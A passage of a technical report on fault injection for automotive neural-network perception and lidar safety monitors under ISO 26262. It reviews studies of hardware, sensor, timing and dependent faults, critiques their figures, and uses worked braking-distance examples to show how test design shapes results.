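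The location of the bit also determines how long the error lasts. A flip in an intermediate result affects only one camera frame, while a flip in a stored weight affects every later frame until the computer reloads the network. A brief disturbance can therefore have the same lasting effect as a permanent fault.

In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* (2025), Nabil, Saied and colleagues injected faults into NVDLA, an Nvidia accelerator design. They ran the circuit on a hardware emulator and its driver software on a virtual processor, so they could test before the chip was manufactured. This set-up was about 1,000 times faster than simulating the whole system. The accelerator ran ResNet18, a network that sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The researchers injected faults into signals they had identified as critical and compared the results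 with a fault-free run. Single faults reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. The paper also calls the 10% a detection rate, which would mean that one fault in ten visibly changed the result. A 95% loss of accuracy would make the network worse than guessing, since a broken network that gave the same answer for every photograph would still be right a tenth of the time. Random failures are also very unlikely to produce 32 independent faults at once, so that test is closer to a shared cause, such as a drop in supply voltage. The study does show that a network can tolerate many isolated faults, so if a tester injects them at random, many of the runs will inject faults that never endanger the car.

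Carmakers also need to know whether the accelerator detects its own faults. Likhopoy, Park and colleagues examined this in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC* for a Samsung accelerator that processes video in cars. Its main protection is a self-test, in which software feeds in fixed data and compares a checksum of the output with a stored value. The team needed 90% diagnostic coverage for ASIL B, aimed for 91.21% to allow for a margin of error, and reached 91.49% after several rounds of improving the test data. In one processing block, a test scenario taken from real software detected only 38% of the faults, and it took eight rounds to reach 82%. Extreme input values worked badly because the circuit clips results that are too large, which can hide a one-bit error.

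The coverage figure includes faults that the team judged harmless. In the largest blocks, the self-test detected 3,827 of 4,694 faults, or 82%. Another 700 counted towards the reported 96% because they could not affect the output or because engineers classed them as safe, for example when they affected only debugging circuits. The campaign covered only permanent faults, so the result gives no evidence about flipped bits.

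The self-test requires no knowledge of the road because it only needs the correct output for a fixed input, so conventional fault injection transfers directly to this hardware. The lidar monitor must handle any faults that the self-test misses or that cause harm before the next self-test runs.

### Software, timing and communication faults

Much of the software in a learned controller is conventional code that resizes images, converts colours, schedules the calculations and passes on the results. An annex to Part 6 of ISO 26262 sorts the ways one piece of software can interfere with another into three groups: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. All three apply to this code. A tester can swap the red and blue channels of an image to represent a programming mistake, overwrite part of the network's memory to represent a faulty neighbouring program, or stop the process.

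Timing faults deserve particular attention because the data can look normal. If the object list reaches the driving software 0.3 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h is 4.2 metres closer to a stationary van than the list indicates. If the software keeps sending the same list, the van appears to stay at a constant distance while the car drives towards it. A watchdog that only checks whether messages arrive will miss this repetition. To inject either fault, the tester stores the real output and sends it late or repeatedly.

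Communication faults also apply unchanged. A message between two computers can arrive corrupted, late, twice or in the wrong order, or fail to arrive, whether or not a neural network produced its contents. Nabil and colleagues tested a controller for SPI, a common serial link between chips, with 82 stuck-signal faults. A checksum detected 48.7% of them, reading the data back 65.0%, and a time limit on each transfer 44.0%. Reading back and the time limit together detected 96.3%, because reading back catches altered data and the time limit catches transfers that never finish. Injecting the same faults into the link between the network and the brakes would test both the link's protection and the lidar monitor behind it.

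### Sensor faults

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults for cameras, lidar and radar, and provides 94 software routines that imitate the faults in recorded sensor data. It sorts the faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. Hardware, calibration and software faults meet ISO 26262's definition of a fault, but rain, fog and glare do not, because the sensor is intact. ISO 21448 classes them as triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can expose a functional insufficiency.

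A camera can drop frames because its timing electronics are failing or because software loses data packets. The tester has to decide whether the network then receives no image, a black image or a repeat of the last good one, since these can lead to very different behaviour. A repeated image is the hardest to notice. If it persists for half a second at 50 km/h, the car travels almost seven metres while the scene appears frozen. The tester should copy what the real camera driver does when a frame is missing. A bench test can then show how many lost frames the car tolerates.

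Misalignment occurs when vibration, heat or a minor knock turns a sensor away from the direction the software assumes. A 1° rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 25 metres away by 0.44 metres to the side, and a 5° rotation shifts it by 2.2 metres, enough to make a van appear to be in the next lane. For a camera, the tester can rotate the images or change the stored mounting angle. The two methods differ slightly because a physically rotated camera also loses part of the scene at one edge.

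The routines have four severity levels and can produce bursts of consecutive faulty frames. They also label every frame with the injected fault, so a tester knows exactly when the fault began. Possenti and colleagues demonstrate the routines with visual examples but do not measure real hardware failures, so anyone who uses the severity levels in a safety argument has to compare them with faulty sensors. Recorded data also doesn't change in response to the car, so a test of emergency braking needs the same faults in a simulator.

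Testers can imitate weather in much the same way as a dirty or ageing lens, by blurring images or removing lidar points. But rain affects both the camera and the lidar, so a realistic run has to degrade both sensors' data by amounts that match the same rainfall. Degrading only the camera images makes the test unrealistically easy for the lidar monitor.

### Wrong outputs when nothing is broken

Each class of fault so far has a physical or logical cause that a tester can reproduce. But when an intact network misses a pedestrian or places one three metres too far to the left, nobody can trace the error to a single weight, because the output depends on millions of them together.

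*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that earlier work tends to mix faults with functional insufficiencies. It proposes describing insufficiencies by the wrong outputs they lead to, because tracing their causes requires detailed knowledge of a system's internals. This allows the paper to study existing automated driving systems from the outside, using video of real traffic.

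The same idea lets testers replace the missing fault with an error injected at the output, whatever its cause. In the example car, a small program between the network and the driving software many times a second receives a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and size. The program can delete a pedestrian's entry, add an entry for an object that does not exist, or alter the position of a real one, all without changing the lidar data.

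Editing the object list works well for testing the lidar monitor because that monitor does not use the network's internal values. It receives the same inputs whether the tester deletes a pedestrian or the network misses one. The method does not work for a monitor that checks the camera images or the network's internal values, such as an out-of-distribution detector. Those remain normal when the tester edits the list, so there is nothing for the detector to flag. Testing it requires real or simulated images that cause the network to fail.

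An end-to-end network has no object list. It turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands, so the tester can change only the commands. Replacing a braking command with zero can represent a missed pedestrian, a misjudged distance or a broken wire. The test still shows whether the lidar monitor responds, but it is harder to relate to a particular perception error.

### An experiment with injected hallucinations

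*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) applies output injection on a large scale. It uses "hallucination" for any false perception that reaches the control software, whether it comes from a sensor, a processor or a network.

In their simulation, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights. Five other vehicles approached on the crossing road at up to 54 km/h and had right of way. The control software predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to pass through one of them. The researchers combined six types of error with different settings, probabilities and durations, which gave 200 test conditions with about 50 runs each. They analysed 9,661 runs with injected errors and 8,695 baseline runs without them.

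The table gives the odds of a collision relative to the baseline. Odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one.

| Injected error | What the control software received | Collision odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing vehicle removed | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All crossing vehicles removed from a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
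| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A vehicle added that did not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Information 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | All distances to the junction multiplied by one random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Only about 1% of the baseline runs ended in a collision, so most runs had no collision even when an error raised the odds fivefold. A tester who injected these errors to evaluate a monitor would find that many of them placed no demand on it.

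The details of the scene mattered as much as the type of error. Removing the first crossing vehicle or adding a false one in its place raised the collision odds about sixfold, but doing the same with the third vehicle reduced them to a quarter of the baseline. Rotating positions by 25° to the right raised the odds more than sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds did not change them significantly. The ranking of error types therefore applies to this junction and should not be used to set priorities for the example car, which faces a van in its own lane.

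The study also compared lasting errors with intermittent ones. For lasting errors, the software chose at random at the start of each run whether to inject the error for the whole run or not at all. The probability of injection was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs contained an error. The collision odds for the whole group were still 3.86 times the baseline, so the odds in the runs that did contain an error must have been considerably higher.

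The same calculation casts doubt on the study's other measure, the shortest distance between the car and a crossing vehicle. This averaged 8.62 metres in the baseline and 1.73 metres less in the lasting-error group. If the 82% of runs in that group without an error had matched the baseline, the rest would have needed a negative average distance. Something other than the injected errors almost certainly reduced the distances when the injection module was on. The collision results look more reliable, because the odds of a collision did not rise at the 1% and 5% settings, where few runs in the lasting-error group contained an error.

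The experiment contained neither a neural network nor a safety monitor. Perception used the simulator's true positions with some sensor noise added, and the control software followed simple rules. The study shows that output injection can produce many dangerous situations, but not how well a monitor would handle them or how often a real network would make such errors.

### Two accounts of faults in learned components

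Researchers disagree more about how well the standard's idea of a fault describes these errors than about how to inject them. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that most of the existing failure analysis still applies. They say that a neuron that randomly changes its connections only appears to be a fault specific to machine learning, because the cause is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the training data, the learning algorithm or the network's layout are specific to machine learning. But in their view, all of these can only make the component produce a wrong output for some input, which is also how most conventional software fails.

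They counted fault injection among the techniques that developers can apply unchanged to a learned component, for example by breaking connections or randomly changing weights. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, repeat the suggestion about weights and add that the method depends on the type of model. They also note that deliberately altering a network during training is instead meant to help it generalise.

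The argument about wrong outputs is sound and justifies output injection, because if every cause ends in a wrong output, a tester can begin with the wrong output. The proposal to change weights is more limited. Flipping one stored bit accurately reproduces a memory fault, but changing many weights at random doesn't correspond to any known event in a car or reproduce the effects of poor training. A network that saw too few pedestrians at dusk during training may perform very well in daylight, while one with randomly changed weights will probably get worse at everything.

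Salay and Czarnecki also hold that every failure on the test data is serious. A very low rate of random hardware failures is acceptable because nobody can eliminate them, but developers can correct a software error once they know of it. Applied strictly, this rule would keep most perception networks off the road. If a network misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians in its test data, further training may correct some of those misses and introduce others. Testers can still use the 200 misses to decide which pedestrians to delete and under what conditions.

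ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a separate subclause on root-cause classes and proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies. Developers adapt ISO 26262 to handle malfunctions and extend ISO 21448 to handle functional insufficiencies. The British standards body BSI illustrates this division with an example about recognising traffic signs. It distinguishes errors caused by functional insufficiencies of the learned component from those caused by random hardware failures and by systematic faults in the platform that runs it. BSI deals with the insufficiencies in the example and assumes that developers address the other two causes elsewhere.

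This division is useful because each cause requires different evidence of how often it occurs. Developers use failure rates for hardware faults and careful development for systematic faults, but they have to measure insufficiencies on representative driving data. Injecting an error provides none of this evidence, because a pedestrian deleted from the object list looks the same whether the deletion represents a flipped bit, a programming mistake or a poorly trained network.

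A fault's cause also matters when it can affect the monitor. A flipped bit in the camera network does not affect the lidar, but heavy rain may degrade both the camera and the lidar, and failure of a shared power supply may shut both down. Root-cause classes can remind a tester to check for such links before assuming that the monitor will work when needed.

### Why independent random errors are a poor stand-in

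The danger a fault creates depends on the pattern of the errors it causes as well as their rate. Suppose two networks each miss 5% of pedestrians, averaged over all frames. One briefly loses every pedestrian now and then, while the other detects 95% of pedestrians in every frame and never detects the rest. The first will usually recover in time to brake, but the second may hit someone it never detected.

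The network must start braking within about 0.63 seconds of losing the van 25 metres ahead, so at ten frames a second, seven consecutive misses create a demand. If the network misses the van in 5% of frames and every frame is independent, the chance of seven misses in a row starting at a given frame is 0.05⁷, or about one in 1.3 billion. If the overall rate is still 5% but a missed van has a 90% chance of being missed again in the next frame, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.9⁶, or about one in 38.

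Real errors are likely to resemble the second case, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If a dark coat against a dark wall confuses the network now, it will probably still do so a tenth of a second later. The intermittent errors that Nascimento and colleagues injected were independent of one another, because the software made a new random draw every 14.5 milliseconds. Even with a 50% chance of an error at each draw, the chance of an error lasting about half a second from a given moment was one in 17 billion. These errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, less than the lasting errors did, even though most runs in the lasting group probably contained no error.

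Injecting independent errors can also make a monitor seem more effective than it is. Some monitors look for objects that appear or vanish implausibly from one frame to the next. Such a monitor should easily detect random deletions, because they make objects flicker, but it would miss a pedestrian whom the network never detects in any frame.

Errors can also be linked across objects. If five people cross together at dusk and the network misses each of them independently 5% of the time, it will miss all five in one frame out of 3.2 million. In practice, the poor light affects all five, which makes missing the whole group more likely. If the tester injects the misses independently, at least one person almost always stays in the object list, and braking for that person protects the others too. To test the monitor against the more dangerous case, the tester has to delete the whole group.

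Dependence between the network's failures and the monitor's has the largest effect on the final result. Suppose the monitor's lidar misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 30% in heavy rain, and heavy rain falls during a tenth of driving time. If demands on the monitor are equally frequent in all weather, the lidar misses the obstacle in about 4% of them. If half of the demands occur in heavy rain because rain also degrades the camera, it misses almost 16%.

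Better error patterns have to come from data. A team can run the network on recorded drives with known object positions, save each sequence of misses and false detections, and replay these sequences in the simulator. The team can also fit a statistical model to the saved sequences and use it to generate new ones. Nascimento and colleagues cite earlier work that used hidden Markov models to learn such time-linked errors from production data. In these models, an unseen state, such as "object currently lost", can persist from one moment to the next. They also note that some error models only distort the data for real objects, so they cannot produce false detections.

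Even good recordings contain few of the rarest errors, which may be the fatal ones. To test the monitor's response, a tester can avoid this problem by keeping the injected error active until the car stops or crashes. This guarantees a hard test without claiming that such errors are common. Estimating how often the monitor will be needed still requires measuring the network in ordinary driving.

| Fault class | Injection method | Does it transfer? |
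|---|---|---|
| Permanent hardware fault in a processor or accelerator | Hold a signal at 0 or 1 in an emulated circuit | Directly |
| Transient hardware fault | Flip one bit in a register, intermediate result or stored weight | Directly |
| Fault in conventional software, including timing | Alter the code or memory, stop a process, or delay or repeat its output | Directly |
| Communication fault | Corrupt, delay, drop, repeat or reorder messages | Directly |
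| Sensor hardware or calibration fault | Drop or freeze frames, remove lidar points, or rotate the data | Directly, if real faulty sensors confirm the severity |
| Rain, fog or glare | Degrade the data of every sensor that the condition affects | By substitute |
| Missed, invented or misplaced object with no fault | Edit the object list, or the driving command if there is no list | By substitute, for monitors that do not examine the network or its input |
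| Fault in the training data or learning algorithm | Inject the resulting wrong outputs | By substitute, for the monitor's response only |
| Frequency and pattern of the network's own errors | None; measure them on representative driving data | Not at all |

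## Injecting faults into the monitor itself

If the processor in the lidar monitor fails, the car drives as before. The network still brakes for queues and pedestrians, so nobody notices the failure until the network misses something, which may be months later. Faults in a function that runs all the time tend to show up in normal driving, but faults in a monitor that acts only on demand do not, so someone has to test whether the monitor still works.

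### How ISO 26262 handles silent failures

A monitor that has failed without anyone noticing has a latent fault, the first of the two faults in a dual-point failure. In Part 4, on system development, ISO (2018) requires developers at ASIL C and D to specify, where applicable, mechanisms that prevent faults from staying latent, and recommends this at ASIL A and B. The usual mechanism is a self-test at power-up, while driving, at power-down or during maintenance. A mechanism used only to prevent latent faults can have a lower ASIL than the requirement it supports. If the lidar monitor's requirement is ASIL D, its start-up test needs at least ASIL B.

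In an example from an annex to Part 5, on hardware, a watchdog that supervises a microcontroller fails at a rate of 40 FIT, or 40 failures per billion hours. ISO assumes that a start-up test finds 90% of those failures, which leaves 4 FIT to count as latent in the standard's latent-fault metric. If a million cars each drove 10,000 hours, about 400 would have a failed watchdog without the test, compared with about 40 with the test and prompt repairs.

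The annex also describes a filter that removes the noise from a faulty component's signal. Because the filter keeps anyone from noticing that the component is broken, nearly all of the component's noise faults count as latent. A lidar monitor that brakes without reporting why could hide a deteriorating camera in the same way. The tester should therefore check that the monitor both brakes and reports why in each intervention.

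The hardware metrics exclude the event most likely to coincide with a latent monitor fault, a network error such as a missed pedestrian, because it is not a hardware fault. In ISO's example, the watchdog catches microcontroller faults that occur at 60 FIT, or once in about 17 million hours. If the example network places a demand on its monitor every 10,000 hours with no hardware fault present, that monitor is needed about 1,700 times as often. Developers should consider the measured demand rate when deciding how often the monitor tests itself. The default limit of one power cycle may be adequate for a private car switched off every evening, but a robotaxi could stay powered up for days.

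ISO 26262 classifies only random hardware faults as latent, but a programming mistake in the monitor can stay hidden just as long. A start-up test may well miss the mistake, particularly if the same team wrote the monitor and the test on the same wrong assumption. Fault injection during development is more likely to find it.

### The AUTOSAR timing monitors

Conventional fault injection applies most directly to a monitor without learned parts, because such a monitor has written requirements, testers can calculate its correct output for any input, and engineers can read its code. The closest precedent is *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR* (Piper, Winter and colleagues, 2015), which tested the timing monitors in a commercial AUTOSAR operating system. Earlier studies had mostly used bit flips and simulations, which represent timing faults poorly, so the researchers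 ran their tests on a real automotive microcontroller.

AUTOSAR has four timing monitors, which limit how long a task runs, how often it starts, how long it holds a shared resource and how long it blocks interrupts. The published case study covers the limits on running time and on holding a resource. Its workload was a hypothetical adaptive cruise control with six tasks that repeated every 10 or 40 milliseconds. When two tasks were ready at once, the one with the higher priority ran first.

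In the first scenario, they made the task that handles the accelerator pedal enter an endless loop 20 seconds into a 45-second run. They compared a reference run with faulty runs in which the running-time monitor was either off or on. With the monitor off, the loop starved a lower-priority task, and the car lost the driver's manual braking and steering inputs. With it on, the operating system stopped the looping task in every cycle, and the braking and steering signals matched the reference run. The accelerator signal was still wrong because the fault was permanent, so the monitor contained the fault without restoring the lost function. Emergency braking can likewise do no more than contain the fault when a perception network fails.

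For the second scenario, Piper and colleagues read the operating system's source code, which none of them had worked with before, and looked for assumptions its developers might have made, such as that a variable had a certain starting value or that an operation always succeeded. They found eleven possible targets. One was a hardware timer that two of the monitors shared. When a task took a monitored resource, the system stored the task's remaining running time and set the timer to either that time or the resource's time limit, whichever was shorter. When the task released the resource, the system was supposed to restore the original timer.

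The researchers made a task loop endlessly while it held a resource, and changed the time limit for holding it between experiments. They wrote the limits directly into the operating system's memory so that they didn't have to rebuild the software each time and could try limits longer than the task's total running-time budget, which the configuration tool would have rejected. Half the limits were below that budget and half above it, so they expected about half the errors to be resource errors and half to be running-time errors.

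The monitors detected every error at the right moment but reported all of them as resource errors. The report was wrong whenever a task overran while holding a resource and had less running time left than resource time. This can also happen with permitted settings. Suppose a task may run for 10 milliseconds and hold a resource for 4. If it takes the resource after 8 milliseconds, it has only 2 milliseconds of running time left, so the running-time limit expires first and the system reports the wrong cause. The error type matters because the carmaker's code uses it to choose the reaction, such as ending the task or shutting down the control unit. The supplier reproduced the bug and fixed it in later releases.

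The researchers found the bug because they had predicted which alarm each setting should produce. A test that recorded only whether the monitor raised an alarm would have passed this software every time. They needed only about 200 experiments, while large campaigns can run to hundreds of thousands. However, reading the code had already led them to the shared timer. They did not compare their approach with random bit flips, so the study does not show how much more efficient their approach is or how many bugs it missed.

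### Faults for the lidar monitor

The same approach works for the lidar monitor. The tester lists the assumptions the monitor's developers made, breaks each one in turn, and writes down the expected response before the run. With its threshold at 5 m/s² and the car at 50 km/h, the monitor should trigger 19.3 metres from a stopped van. It has to send the braking command by the time the car is 16.2 metres from the van, which leaves a margin of 0.22 seconds.

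**Stale point clouds.** The monitor treats each lidar scan as new. If the tester freezes the scan when the van is 30 metres away, the monitor keeps calculating a required deceleration of 3.2 m/s² and does not intervene. One second later it is too late to stop. A check on the scan's timestamp should catch this, so the tester should also repeat the old scan with a fresh timestamp, as a sensor with partly frozen software might.

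If the wheel sensors wrongly report 45 km/h instead of 50, the monitor triggers at 15.6 metres and the car hits the van at 11 km/h. The lidar data could expose the error, because a stationary van gets 1.39 metres closer with each scan, whereas it would get only 1.25 metres closer at the reported speed.

If the monitor stores its braking threshold as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping a single bit can change 5 into 2.5, 7 or 20. A threshold of 2.5 makes the monitor brake too early, and 20 virtually disables it. A range check would probably reject 20, since no ordinary car brakes that hard, but it might accept 7, and the car would then hit the van at 23 km/h. A checksum over the settings should catch all three changes, but not a valid settings file meant for a car with better brakes, so the tester should load one of those too.

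ISO gives the example of a brake control unit that disables cruise-control braking when a command fails its error check. This is sensible for ordinary commands because it prevents unwanted braking, but if the unit treats the monitor's emergency braking command the same way, one corrupted message could disable emergency braking. A monitor that repeats its command every 20 milliseconds could lose about ten messages in a row and still stop the car in time. The tester should drop one message, then ten, then all of them, and check whether the monitor detects that the car is not slowing down.

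These collision speeds assume that the monitor reacts instantly. Processing time and the wait for the next scan would make them higher.

A monitor that detects its own fault also needs a safe response. Braking hard on an open road because a scan has frozen would create a new danger, so the car might instead slow down and pull over. The requirement has to specify the response so that the tester can tell whether the monitor reacted correctly.

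### Pairing monitor faults with controller faults

None of these faults causes a collision if the network detects the van and brakes by itself. To test for a dual-point failure, the tester must also inject a fault into the controller. Piper and colleagues noted with surprise that AUTOSAR's fault models did not include simultaneous faults, even though ISO 26262 explicitly covers dual-point failures.

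The tester should inject the monitor fault first, allow the self-tests their full permitted time to find it, and only then inject the second fault by deleting the van from the network's object list. If the monitor fault affects only the start-up test or stored settings, the tester should restart the car between the two injections.

| Monitor fault | Controller fault | Result if the monitor fault goes unnoticed |
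|---|---|---|
| Lidar scan frozen with the van 30 m away | Van deleted from the object list | Collision at 50 km/h |
| Speed reported as 45 km/h | Van placed in the next lane | Collision at 11 km/h |
| Threshold changed from 5 to 7 m/s² | Object list frozen while the van is far away | Collision at 23 km/h |
| All brake commands from the monitor lost | Controller keeps requesting constant speed | Collision at 50 km/h |

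A completely dead monitor cannot stop the car, so a paired test of that case checks whether the car detects the monitor fault in time. The run passes if the car reports the monitor fault and slows down or stops before the controller fails. One controller fault is usually enough for this test, because a dead monitor doesn't respond to any of them. For partial monitor faults, the tester should vary the controller fault and its duration, because a monitor with a slightly wrong speed may still prevent a collision if the network reacts late, but not if the network never reacts.

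### Testing whether the two are independent

Paired tests inject two separate faults, but in a real car a single cause may produce both. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* calls two failures dependent when the probability that both occur is not the product of their separate probabilities. The standard distinguishes common-cause failures, in which one event disables two elements, from cascading failures, in which the failure of one element disables another. The accelerator task that starved the braking task was a cascading failure, and a camera network could starve a monitor on the same processor in the same way.

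Even a weak dependence between demands on the monitor and its outages can greatly increase how often they coincide. Suppose demands arise once every 10,000 hours and the monitor is out of action for one ten-thousandth of the time. If the two are independent, a demand arises during an outage once in 100 million hours. If one demand in a thousand has a cause that also disables the monitor, that cause alone produces a coincidence every 10 million hours, ten times as often.

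In *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis using PSS*, Jang, Kim and colleagues at Samsung and Cadence tested a simulated automotive chip for dependent failures by injecting faults into memory shared by several processor cores. They corrupted stored data, damaged the tables that translate memory addresses, and reset cores during recovery. At the same time, they disturbed the recovery by changing clock speeds and switching cores off and on. A test generator combined these events into hundreds of scenarios, and the team recorded which combination delayed recovery most. In one scenario, an error occurred in a part of the memory that a core had locked, which could leave the other cores waiting indefinitely.

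Jang and colleagues do not say how many dependent failures they found. They also call the longest recovery time the "maximum FTTI", although recovery has to fit within the FTTI. The method is still useful for the example car if the network and the monitor share a chip or memory.

To test independence, the tester injects one fault at a point that both functions depend on:

- **Clock:** Slow the shared clock by a fifth. The monitor then scans eight times a second instead of ten, while its own log still shows ten. A watchdog on the same clock would not notice.
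- **Power:** Lower the shared supply voltage gradually, since a partial drop can corrupt calculations without switching anything off. The brakes should still receive a valid command from somewhere.
- **Memory:** Corrupt a region that both functions read, or make the network fill the memory connection with traffic so that the lidar data arrives late.
- **Sensors:** Lower the wheel-speed reading that both functions use. The separate lidar offers little protection if the controller and the monitor both think the car is slower than it is.
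- **Calibration:** Change the shared file that describes how the camera and lidar are mounted. An error of a few degrees then shifts the van to the side for both sensors. They agree with each other, so comparing them reveals nothing.

If the car passes, the result covers only the dependencies that the tester thought of. Part 9 of ISO 26262 therefore contains a separate analysis of dependent failures, which should list the shared parts before testing starts. The wiring diagram is a good starting point, but it will not show, for example, that a technician aligned both sensors with the same bent target.

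### When the monitor is itself learned

Some monitors contain a neural network of their own, such as one that flags unfamiliar images. A tester can still freeze such a monitor's input, delay its alarm, corrupt its threshold or flip bits in its weights. The monitor can also share a clock or a power supply with the controller. The expected response to many injected faults is as clear as it is for the lidar monitor. If the alarm normally takes 50 milliseconds and the tester delays it by a second, a timing monitor should report the delay regardless of what the image contains.

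Flipped weights are harder to judge, because the network may keep running and give slightly different answers. The tester can run the same recorded images with and without the fault and compare the results image by image. If the network otherwise gives repeatable results, any difference comes from the fault. Suppose the network misses 20 of 1,000 dangerous images without the fault and 24 with it. The comparison shows exactly which misses are new, but whether they matter depends on how often such images occur on the road.

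The 20 original misses are a different problem. Given the correct distance and speed, the rule-based lidar monitor must brake for a van at 19 metres, and one failure is enough to show a defect. The learned monitor has no written rule for which images should trigger an alarm, and a correct answer for one van is little evidence that it will be right about the next, so its developers have to estimate how often it misses danger on a representative sample of scenes.

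Self-tests don't reveal these misses. The monitor could correctly flag a stored test image at every start and still fail on a pedestrian at dusk. Nothing has broken, so the miss is not a latent fault under ISO 26262, although it leaves the car just as unprotected as a latent fault would.

A learned monitor can also share a weakness with the controller that a wiring diagram would not show. If the developers trained both on recordings with few pedestrians at dusk, both may fail in the same scene, even if they run on separate computers with separate power supplies. The team could remove a type of scene from both training sets, retrain the networks and count how often they fail together. This would be a kind of common-cause injection, but it would be expensive and would test only the gap the team created.

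## Choosing where and when to inject

Besides a fault from the fault list, every test run needs a location, a start time and a duration, and there are quickly too many combinations to test. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) considered a program that runs for one second and uses one megabyte of memory. On a simple processor with a billion cycles per second, a single bit flip can occur in about 8.4 quadrillion combinations of bit and cycle. Testing them all at normal speed would take 266 million years of computing time. Testers can run only a tiny share of these combinations, and how they choose that share strongly affects the result.

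### Location, time and duration

For random hardware faults, testers usually choose where and when to inject at random. Efody's *Whose fault is it?* describes a procedure for ISO 26262 in which the tester picks random pairs of a signal in the chip and a clock cycle from existing tests, flips the signal in that cycle, and compares the outcome with the reference run. Every cycle is an equally good choice because a transient fault is equally likely in each.

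Random timing can miss states that are brief but important. If the lidar monitor waits 0.1 seconds for another scan to confirm an obstacle, a random start time in a 60-second run falls into that wait once in 600 tries on average. Testers therefore also use software-state triggers, which inject the fault when a variable in the running program takes a chosen value. For the lidar monitor, the states to cover include the start-up self-test, normal scanning, the wait for confirmation and an intervention in progress.

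An injected fault's duration should depend on whether its physical cause is permanent, transient or intermittent. For late sensor data, the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues offers delays of one, two, four or eight frames. At ten frames a second, these delays last 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 11 metres in that time. Their radar delivers only four frames a second, so the same settings delay its data by up to two seconds. A test plan should therefore give durations in seconds, and the tester should lengthen the fault until the outcome changes, to find how long a fault the monitor tolerates.

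Start time and duration also interact. In junction tests by Nascimento and colleagues, lasting perception errors began at the start of the run, when the car was still 250 metres away, so their results don't cover a lasting error that begins when the car is almost too close to stop.

### Leaving out faults that cannot matter

Many faults have no effect. The corrupted signal may not change the circuit's output, or the program may overwrite the wrong value before using it. Engineers call this masking, and they can often predict it and skip the simulation run. Efody limits the simulation to the part of the circuit that the fault can reach and that can influence a safety-critical output. If the test ends while the fault is still in that part, engineers usually count it as dangerous as a precaution.

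Schirmeier and colleagues explain a similar method for memory. Suppose a program writes a value in cycle 4 and reads it in cycle 11. A bit flip at any time in between has the same effect, so one run can represent all seven times. A flip after the last read and before the next write has no effect. In their small example, with nine bits and twelve cycles, the method reduces 108 runs to 8. In a real benchmark program, it reduced about 150 million runs to 19,553 without losing any information.

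After this reduction in runs, the tester has to weight each run by the number of faults it represents before reporting a failure rate. Suppose four of the eight remaining runs fail, and each of those four represents seven possible faults. Then 28 of the original 108 faults cause a failure, a rate of 26%, whereas counting runs without weights would give 50%.

Even a correctly weighted percentage can mislead. Schirmeier and colleagues added four instructions that do nothing to the start of a short program, and the share of harmless faults rose from 62.5% to 75%. The program was no safer, because the extra instructions only made it run longer and so added moments when a fault could do no damage. In one of their benchmarks, a real protective measure raised the share of harmless faults from 87.1% to 98.8%, but the number of faults that caused a failure increased more than fivefold because the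 protected program took 32 times as long. They recommend comparing such programs by their absolute number of failures.

A driving test is just as easy to dilute. If the tester injects faults at random times, adding a minute of empty road to each run will make more of the faults harmless and the car appear more robust. These pruning methods don't help either, because they trace data through a circuit or a program and cannot show what is on the road, such as a van in the lane.

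### The same fault at three distances

Suppose the example network loses a stationary obstacle while the car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. The injected fault is identical in every run, and only the gap to the obstacle changes. The time-budget formula gives very different limits:

| Gap when the network loses the obstacle | Latest time for braking to take hold | Time left for detection |
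|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.0 s | 1.7 s |
| 25 m | 0.93 s | 0.63 s |
| 15 m | 0.21 s | None, because the brakes need 0.3 s |

The 15-metre case could arise when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars and the network immediately loses the person. On these figures, no monitor could prevent the collision. If the car slows a little while the brake pressure builds, about 0.06 seconds remain, which is less than the time between two lidar scans. Testers can use a run at this distance to measure how much the monitor slows the car before impact, but not to compare monitors by whether they avoid the collision.

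Now compare two monitors, one that sends its braking command 0.5 seconds after the loss and one that takes 1.0 second. The faster monitor succeeds at 40 and 25 metres, and the slower one only at 40. In 100 runs, their pass rates depend on how the tester distributes the injections:

| Runs at 40 / 25 / 15 m | Pass rate, 0.5 s monitor | Pass rate, 1.0 s monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 95% | 90% |
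| 5 / 90 / 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | 20% | 10% |

The two monitors look almost equally good with the first mix, but the slower one looks useless with the second. A tester would report 100% for both monitors if every run were at 40 metres, and 0% if every run were at 15 metres. A slow monitor that scored 90% in one laboratory could even appear better than a fast one that scored 20% in another.

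The mix matters differently for a monitor that does not use the network's output and brakes when the required deceleration reaches 5 m/s². It triggers 19.3 metres from a stopped van whether the network stops detecting the van at 40 metres or at 25. These runs are practically the same test, so repeating them at longer distances raises the pass count without adding evidence.

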